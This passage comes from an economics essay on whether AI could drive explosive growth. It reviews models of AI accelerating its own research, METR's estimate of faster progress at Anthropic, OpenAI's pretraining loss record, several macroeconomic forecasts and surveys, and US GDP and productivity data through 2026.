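By Kording and Marinescu's count, roughly three in ten American workers need to use their feet or legs at work. China has sustained an investment rate of about 43 per cent, so robots at that price would make explosive growth harder without ruling it out. Mass production should make them cheaper, and more efficient models would reduce the cost of the computing. But Erdil and Besiroglu's $100,000 figure is for a spot-welding machine, and a robot that could install a transformer might cost a good deal more.

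Even cheap robots would take time to build in large numbers. If a robot factory and its suppliers can build a complete copy of themselves in two years, they can grow by at most 41 per cent a year. If the copy takes ten years, the limit is 7 per cent. The slowest component to expand limits growth, so a factory that can reproduce its robot arms in six months would still have to wait for memory chips if a new chip plant takes three years to build.

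## AI laboratories: whether thinking can replace computing power

AI companies need chips to improve their models as well as to run them. Researchers have to train models with a new method to see whether it works. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 per cent to the final training of released models.

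AI research has two main inputs, thinking and computing power for experiments, and AI can now supply much of the thinking. If thinking can stand in for experiments (σ above 1), better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. If it can't (σ below 1), laboratories will soon have many more ideas than they can test. AI systems that do research also need computing power for their thinking. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

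### When improvement sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. In their model, better algorithms make models more capable for the same amount of training, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if

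return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues set the first term, the return to research effort, to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This means that 10 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 10 per cent more efficient.

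The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Data on past models imply that a 10 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points. With these numbers, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

Suppose a company increases its research effort by 10 per cent. Its algorithms eventually become 10 per cent more efficient than they would have been, and its models gain 0.6 points. If each point raises research effort by just over 15 per cent, the gain adds another 10 per cent to effort, and the next round is as large as the first. If each point adds only 9 per cent, the second increase in effort is 5.5 per cent and the third is 3 per cent. The increases keep shrinking towards zero, and the algorithms end up about 24 per cent more efficient.

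The 9 per cent is a rough estimate for recent years. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A productivity gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, is a fourfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

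The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Engineers probably overstate how much AI helps them, and coding is only part of research. But algorithms may improve much faster than threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that they improve severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that some estimates could be off by nearly a factor of ten. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, below the estimated 9.

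A loop that sustains itself today may not last. If σ is below 1, each improvement in AI adds less to research effort as thinking becomes plentiful while experiments remain scarce.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If companies responded by using much more computing per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

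The first version of the calculation gives σ = 2.58, which means that if the price of computing halved relative to wages, a company would use about six times as much computing per researcher.

The second version counts experiments instead of calculations, and assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a thousandfold. A test a tenth the size of the largest run then costs 100 times as much as before. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, but companies kept paying for them. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

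The choice between these versions decides whether software could improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithms, A, improve at the rate

θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

where θ is a constant, φ measures how existing algorithms affect the search for new ones, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds it up. They then suppose that AI can do all of a researcher's thinking. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so thinking grows with A, but computing for experiments doesn't. For illustration, take φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, and give computing half the weight in research effort:

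| σ between computing and thinking | Condition for explosive improvement | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so it happens |
| Exactly 1 | φ + λ × (weight on thinking) > 1 | 0.85, so it doesn't |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so it doesn't |

If φ were above 1, a fixed team of human researchers would improve algorithms at an ever faster rate, even without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so in practice a σ below 1 rules out an explosion based on software alone.

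Experiments may have to get larger. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, new algorithms save more computing in larger models, so a small test could miss a valuable idea. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have looked for and found such algorithms because they were building larger models. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might look for different algorithms.

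AI could also make small experiments more informative. If researchers can reliably predict a large model's behaviour from a test a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power one full-size test would need. Better prediction would directly replace computing with thinking, but researchers can't tell from pre-2025 data how much AI will improve it.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing at every company, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. The second version therefore assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although it is meant to measure how that number, among other quantities, responds to prices.

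The first version's σ is not robust either, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently. They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moves σ from above 1 to below 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

### Anthropic's faster progress

Better evidence might come from a company whose researchers already use powerful AI. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, computing power and staff numbers. Their main finding was that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

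Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI's help with research causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

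Outsiders can't check that share. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

If METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each normally supplies half of the progress and computing power grows at its usual pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) uses a range of two to three times for this speedup in algorithms. If thinking and experiments matter equally and σ = 1, research thinking must speed up by the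 square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up from internal models. Other evidence is harder to convert into a single number. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

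The following table uses the standard formula with equal weights, and holds computing for experiments at its old pace:

| Speed-up of research thinking | Speed-up of algorithms at σ = 0 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 12 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| No limit | 1 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

If AI alone is making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, σ must be above 0.5. The evidence doesn't narrow σ much further, because the estimate depends on how much faster researchers think. The same 2.5 implies a σ of about 0.7 if they think 12 times as fast, about 1 if they think six times as fast, and perfect substitution if they think only four times as fast.

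More computing for experiments could explain part of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing isn't the cause. But a company can also expand the computing it uses for experiments, and *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do so once AI made its researchers more productive. Tadepalli calculates that, if it did, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 per cent to under 50.

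Tadepalli's formula gives thinking an exponent of 0.55 and computing 0.45. To double progress through thinking alone, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast. If computing for experiments also doubled relative to its old trend, they would have to work only twice as fast. The acceleration would then be much weaker evidence that thinking can replace computing, even if AI was the reason Anthropic bought the extra chips.

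A new training method is another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems step by step. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced these models in 2024, but Anthropic's did not until late 2025. Anthropic may simply have adopted the method on a large scale a year later.

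This explanation fits the timing well, and METR itself doubts that AI caused most of the initial acceleration. The evidence that AI is sustaining the faster pace now is redacted, so the explanation can't be tested against it. Data from the next year should help, because a single new method should eventually stop adding to the growth rate, while a strengthening feedback loop should raise it further.

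### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November, provides a different kind of evidence. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI measured this loss on text from its own code and released the record as a possible basis for shared safety standards.

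*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 per cent for the model with the lowest loss.

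Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. With equal weights and σ = 1, making research seven times as fast would require researchers to think 49 times as fast. That is far more than even Anthropic's staff report, so the faster fall in loss should not be read as AI having made research seven times as fast.

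Loss also falls when a company trains a larger model for longer. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing power within a few months. METR's two rates imply that loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year from late 2022 to late 2026, about twice the early rate but only a third of the recent one.

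The measurements may also exaggerate the change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI had little unseen text to test its models on, and that a switch in how they split text into pieces may have affected the comparison. According to the post, though, measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Pretraining also leaves out a large part of what makes a model useful. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as coding and solving scientific problems.

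OpenAI's scores on broader capability indices show no matching break. METR's suggested explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer answers, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis. For now, the loss record is good evidence that pretraining can still improve quickly. It provides almost no information about σ, which can't be estimated unless OpenAI publishes how much computing went into each model and into the experiments behind it.

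### Faster AI research and the rest of the economy

AI could improve very quickly at AI research without raising growth much elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. AI needs only the narrow capabilities to speed up its own improvement. A program that makes training faster is easy to test automatically, so AI can practise writing such programs millions of times, but it can't practise negotiating with a supplier or caring for a patient in the same way.

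METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, where this difference matters most. Such progress would still be valuable in software and mathematics but might leave messier work almost unchanged.

A fast period of self-improvement could also end soon. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no computing power, the same chips would train at most twice as many models. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip.

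If AI becomes good at most cognitive work, faster AI research mainly makes the gains arrive sooner. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.3 for the whole economy, free cognitive labour raised output by 19 per cent. Spread over ten years, that gain would add about 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth. If AI research moved twice as fast and the gain arrived in five years, it would add about 3.5 points. Output would reach the same ceiling either way unless the new AI also relieved shortages elsewhere, and drug trials and planning permission would take as long as before.

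But laboratories might use their faster research to remove some of these limits. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while people use them. These would help most where examples are scarce or expensive to collect, as they are for much of what robots would need to learn to build power plants and chip factories.

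## Forecasts for the whole economy and the growth record so far

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. In the most extreme of three scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026, AI adds more than 6 points a year by 2030, about 90 times as much. Both figures come from established economists using similar mathematics. They differ because they use different assumptions about how many tasks AI takes over, how quickly, and what remains scarce.

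### Acemoglu's formula

Acemoglu's estimate needs only one multiplication:

gain in TFP = share of tasks that AI does × average cost saving on those tasks

Earlier studies suggested that AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23 per cent of these, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. In experiments, AI saved about 27 per cent of labour costs, or 14.4 per cent of total costs, because tasks also need equipment and buildings. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years.

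Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula and got 0.7 points a year, ten times as much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5 to 1.3 points. Assumptions can produce a tenfold difference without being extreme, because the formula multiplies the inputs together. If AI can help with 60 per cent of tasks, is profitable to use for 46 per cent of these, and saves 23 per cent of their total cost, the gain over ten years is 6.3 per cent.

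Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. The experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and the 23 per cent figure came from a study of computer vision. The formula also works only for fairly small changes, and it leaves out new ideas that AI might discover.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses much larger inputs. Charles Jones, one of its five economists, has no obvious reason to exaggerate, given his work on weak links. The paper presents its scenarios as illustrations and attaches no probabilities to them.

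In their model AI does only cognitive work, in occupations that employ 62 per cent of American workers, and σ between tasks is 0.5.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on those tasks, compared with no AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
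| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Acemoglu's formula nearly reproduces the TFP row. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 per cent of tasks, the gain on each is 0.8 in logarithms, and labour receives 60 per cent of income. Multiplying these gives 14.4 per cent, close to the full model's 13.4 per cent. The modest scenario has almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's estimate, but reaches them by 2030 instead of over ten years.

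GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP because higher returns lead companies to build more machines and data centres. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 per cent larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital responds readily to higher returns, since companies can raise money worldwide and build computing capacity in a year or two. If capital responds a third as strongly, the gain in GDP falls from 32 to 21 per cent. Turbine orders stretch to 2031, so the lower figure seems at least as plausible.

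The 15.4 per cent growth rate is for a single year in which AI is spreading very fast. The model stops in 2030 and contains no robots. If AI eventually did all the cognitive work and nothing else changed, growth would slow again. Faster research raises labour productivity in the model by well under 1 per cent, even in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound because they leave out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

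### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti include more of that feedback and look much further ahead. In their model, the economy spends a fixed share of output on research. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Ideas get harder to find at the rate given earlier (β = 3), and σ between tasks is 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In one, machines keep the lead over people that the pair estimated for American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

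| | Past trends continue | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

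The strength of the feedback explains most of the difference. If output rises by 1 per cent, research spending does too, which eventually adds a third of a per cent to the stock of ideas. If past trends continue, those ideas raise output by 0.95 per cent, so each round of feedback is slightly smaller than the last and growth speeds up without exploding. If machines improve like computers, the same ideas raise output by 2.06 per cent, and each round is larger than the last.

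In the fast simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so the model must omit whatever would prevent it, such as a shortage of energy. Tasks that Jones and Tonetti think may need people for several decades include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. If 3 per cent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve.

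If past trends continue, income will follow almost the same path over the next 75 years whether or not machines can ever do those last tasks. The speed of automation matters much more over that period.

In the very long run, with a feedback of 0.95, the formula gives growth of 19 per cent a year if the population grows by 1 per cent a year, but only about 6 per cent if it grows by a third of a per cent. The slow simulation therefore forecasts slow acceleration, and its growth rate in the distant future depends on small differences in numbers that nobody can measure well.

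The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate, so it works better as a picture of what would follow if all machines began to improve like computers than as a forecast. Its results have also changed a good deal. On 1 May 2026, about a month after the draft with these figures, Jones presented slides in which growth in the fast case reached 13 per cent, which Bayesian Investor dates to 2040. Growth in the slow case rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

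### Critics of the simulations

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in the model is specific to AI. The model assumes that one stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas companies would surely direct research at the tasks that hold them back, which would weaken the bottlenecks. But companies had the same incentive in the past, so the historical rate of automation already includes its effect. To speed up growth, AI would have to make research on bottleneck tasks easier than it used to be.

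Coey suggests that AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would change how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β fell from 3 to 2, the feedback in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number can grow much faster than the human workforce.

Coey admits that suggesting such changes is easier than building the models, but some such models already exist. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which progress in one field of research contributes to progress in others. In this model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough.

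Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, mainly disputes the timing. He expects robots to match a typical person at general work around 2030, while the slow simulation implies the 2040s or later. He argues that once people are no longer the weak links, σ between human and machine tasks will stop mattering and other constraints, such as energy, will limit growth instead.

The model gives an idea of how fast automation would have to be to produce the 30 per cent growth he expects by 2040. If capital's share of income is stable, automation adds x/(1 − σ) to growth, where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks automated each year. With σ = 0.3, x would have to be about 21 per cent, which would automate half of the remaining tasks every three years. The historical estimate of x is 1.7 per cent a year.

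Once a robot can do a job, companies also need to build a lot of copies of it. Suppose they have a million robots in 2030 and the number grows by 41 per cent a year, the fastest rate possible if factories take two years to copy themselves. They would have about 31 million by 2040, compared with 164 million American workers today. Robots can work longer hours than people, and factories might copy themselves faster, but McCluskey's forecast depends on both manufacturing and software going very well.

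### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu's argument for explosive growth starts from a standard result in growth theory. A country that doubles its workers, machines and buildings should be able to do everything it did before twice over, so its output should at least double. It would also have twice as many researchers, whose ideas everyone can use. With β = 3, twice as much research eventually makes productivity 26 per cent higher, and output rises to about 2.5 times its old level.

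Today a country can't use this to accelerate growth for long, because richer families don't generally have more children, so extra output doesn't produce extra workers. Companies could, however, spend their profits on more AI workers, who would produce more ideas and more output, which would pay for still more AI workers. If research keeps up, each doubling of inputs takes about a fifth less time than the one before. If the first took 10 years, the next would take 7.9, the one after that 6.3, and infinitely many doublings would take 48 years in total.

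In *The Great Inflection?*, an Asterisk debate about explosive growth, Besiroglu argues that acceleration is normal over long enough periods. Economies grow much faster now than before the industrial revolution, and farming societies probably grew faster than hunter-gatherers. This is a good reason to doubt that growth must stay at 2 per cent. But there have been very few such accelerations, and the first two were thousands of years apart.

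In the theory, AI removes the shortage of workers but leaves every other bottleneck in place. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss many of these, including regulation and people's preference for services provided by humans. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

Growth could become very fast well before AI can do every task. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated 30 per cent of economically useful tasks, and exceeding 30 per cent requires automating about 50 to 70 per cent of them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about half of all tasks between 1950 and 2023, while growth stayed near 2 per cent a year. That automation was spread over 73 years, and a similar change within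 a decade could raise annual growth much more.

Growth forecasts can also be inferred from companies' investment plans. Large technology companies spent roughly $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and may spend $1.09 trillion in 2027. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) model how large a boom would justify such spending. Their model implies that average growth rises from 2 to 7 per cent, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. The model has no frictions, and companies can be wrong, as many were in the dot-com boom. Rising memory prices also account for much of the planned spending, so the total overstates how much new capacity companies expect to get.

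### Surveys and a bet

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records, and the public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 per cent a year. Typical official and private forecasts were 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 for the long run.

They also asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can help in any home or factory. In this scenario, experts expected growth of around 4 per cent, and economists 3.5 per cent by 2050. These numbers are strikingly low. In most of the models above, growth would be far faster if machines could do nearly everything as cheaply as people. The respondents must therefore expect people to adopt AI very slowly, or other bottlenecks to be severe. The instructions reminded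 them that regulation and social norms could delay adoption.

Respondents disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. The survey came out in March 2026, before the year's most impressive AI results. But respondents who doubted AI's economic effects because of bottlenecks such as hospitals and building permits have little reason to change their forecasts now that AI is better at mathematics.

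Korinek and colleagues' survey of 10,980 American adults points to faster growth. They asked how capable AI would be by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, then put the answers into their model. The median result was growth of 5.3 per cent in 2030. But respondents did not forecast growth themselves, and about 30 per cent thought AI would save no time even on tasks suited to it.

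Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows an explosion, but think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. For double-digit growth, they argue, five things all have to happen:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting to things that need human work or scarce materials.
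- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

A short burst of growth may not require every condition on this list. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 per cent in 2030 with hardly any contribution from research. Sustaining such a rate for decades would probably require the fifth condition as well.

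Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about the size of the economy before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year. One that grows by 16.6 per cent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Thinking about size first is a useful check on casual forecasts, though it works better for predictions of lasting growth than for predictions of one or two extraordinary years.

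Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* reports a bet agreed in August 2026, in which Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not win the bet.

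The odds of four to one imply a 20 per cent chance of such growth. Neither side would expect to profit if that were the true chance, so the fast-growth side presumably thinks it is higher. If its members won, they would probably already be much richer and an extra dollar would mean less to them, so they had reason to ask for generous odds.

### Who would buy the output

Most of these forecasts assume that firms can sell whatever they produce. Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, questions that assumption in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (2026). Rungcharoenkitkul argues that automation raises the share of output that goes into investment and could leave AI companies with too small a consumer market to reward further innovation. The bank's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes the same mechanism.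 As income moves from workers to the owners of capital, firms may foresee weak sales and decide not to automate the next task.

Suppose, as in the extreme scenario, that AI raises an economy's output from 100 to 132 while labour's share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Workers still earn about 60, but owners' income rises from 40 to about 73. If workers spend everything and owners spend half, consumer spending rises from 80 to 96. If owners spend only a tenth, it rises from 64 to 67, although output has risen by 32. Investors would have to buy the rest of the extra output as new machines and data centres, and they will not do that for ever if consumers aren't buying much more.

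In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas found that the research behind the main growth forecasts shows no collapse in demand. That is weak reassurance, because standard growth models assume that people invest whatever they save. The model behind Anthropic's scenarios also leaves out the possibility that job losses depress demand. Governments could relieve a shortage of demand by taxing profits and paying benefits, or by setting up a public wealth fund that gives everyone a share of capital income. Weak demand seems more likely to slow a boom that has already begun than to prevent one.

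### The forecasts side by side

The forecasts measure slightly different things, but the differences between GDP, income per person and productivity are small compared with the gaps between them.

| Source | Forecast | Main bottleneck assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year added to productivity growth for ten years | AI can do few tasks profitably |
| Cowen | About 0.5 points a year added to growth | People, institutions, energy and law |
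| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year added to productivity growth for ten years | As Acemoglu, but AI can do more |
| Jones and Tonetti, past trends | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Tasks that machines are slow to take over |
| Karger and colleagues, survey | 2.5% a year, or about 4% if AI advances rapidly | Slow adoption, regulation and infrastructure |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% in 2030 | Adoption, the supply of capital, and physical work |
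| Moll and Imas | 4–5% a year over 10 to 15 years | Slow automation, scarce inputs, human services and demand |
| Wachter and Wachter | 7% a year on average, if investment plans are justified | None; the model has no frictions |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-like progress | Near 10% a year by 2040, or 13% in later slides | The shrinking set of tasks that people still do |
| Marginal Revolution, terms of the bet | 20% chance of 15% growth in one year by 2033 | None stated |
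| Epoch AI | Over 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated | Tasks not yet automated |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year by 2040 | Robot hardware until about 2030, then energy |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About a 50% chance of at least 30% a year by 2100, given AI that can replace most labour | Regulation and inputs that cannot be expanded |
| Rungcharoenkitkul | No figure; automation may stall | Consumer demand |

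### Growth in 2025 and 2026

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That quarter alone doesn't show that an AI boom has begun, because growth also reached 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and then fell to 0.2 per cent by the end of that year, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Over the first three quarters of 2026, growth averaged about 2.9 per cent.

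The BEA also revises these figures a lot. Its *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gave a first estimate of 3.4 per cent for third-quarter growth. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 per cent, and the figure is now 2.2 per cent. Each revision is at least as large as the yearly effect that Aghion and Bunel expect from AI.

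Some of the growth comes from building data centres, which counts towards GDP as it happens, whether or not anyone later does useful work with them. American companies import much of the equipment, and the BEA subtracts imports when it calculates GDP, so the boom adds less to GDP than companies spend on it. Productivity is a better measure of whether AI is making the rest of the economy more efficient.

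Output per hour has been growing faster. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts its growth at 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4 per cent since 2022. The gain is substantial, but growth is still below the 3 per cent of the computer boom around 2000.

AI probably explains little of this improvement. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that its effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. Korinek and colleagues' starting values allow a rough check. They assume that in mid-2026 AI could do 14 per cent of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 per cent of all work. By the formula, this raises TFP by only 0.25 to 0.4 per cent. Output per hour might have risen by twice as much if companies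 also invested more. By comparison, the faster productivity growth since 2022 adds up to about 4 per cent.

Comparisons between industries give a similar picture, with some hints of an AI effect. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found faster productivity growth in industries that use more AI, but a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains, and AI adoption explains little of the overall change. Syverson (2026) compared the rise in each sector's contribution to productivity growth with how many of its firms used AI in 2025. Contributions rose more in sectors with heavier AI use, but the link could be due to chance. Even a statistically clear link would not prove that AI was the cause, since fast-growing industries such as software also tend to try new tools first.

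Carl Benedikt Frey, who coined the term "verification tax", expects AI to contribute less to productivity than the computer revolution did. The data so far fit that view, but they would also fit the early stage of a larger boom. Geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* interprets the recent figures much more optimistically and refers to the "J-curve", a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described. When firms adopt a major new technology, they first spend time and money on training and reorganisation. Statisticians count these inputs but miss much of what the firms are building, so measured productivity dips before it rises.

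The J-curve resembles David's account of electric motors and is just as hard to refute while the gains have yet to appear. It would be more convincing if firms that reorganised around AI early began to clearly outperform the others.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP can leave out a benefit entirely when AI is free or very cheap. Suppose a lawyer charges $500 to write a simple will, and someone uses a free AI system instead. That person has a will and $500 to spend on something else, but GDP includes no legal service. If everyone did this, the legal industry's measured output would shrink while people became better off.

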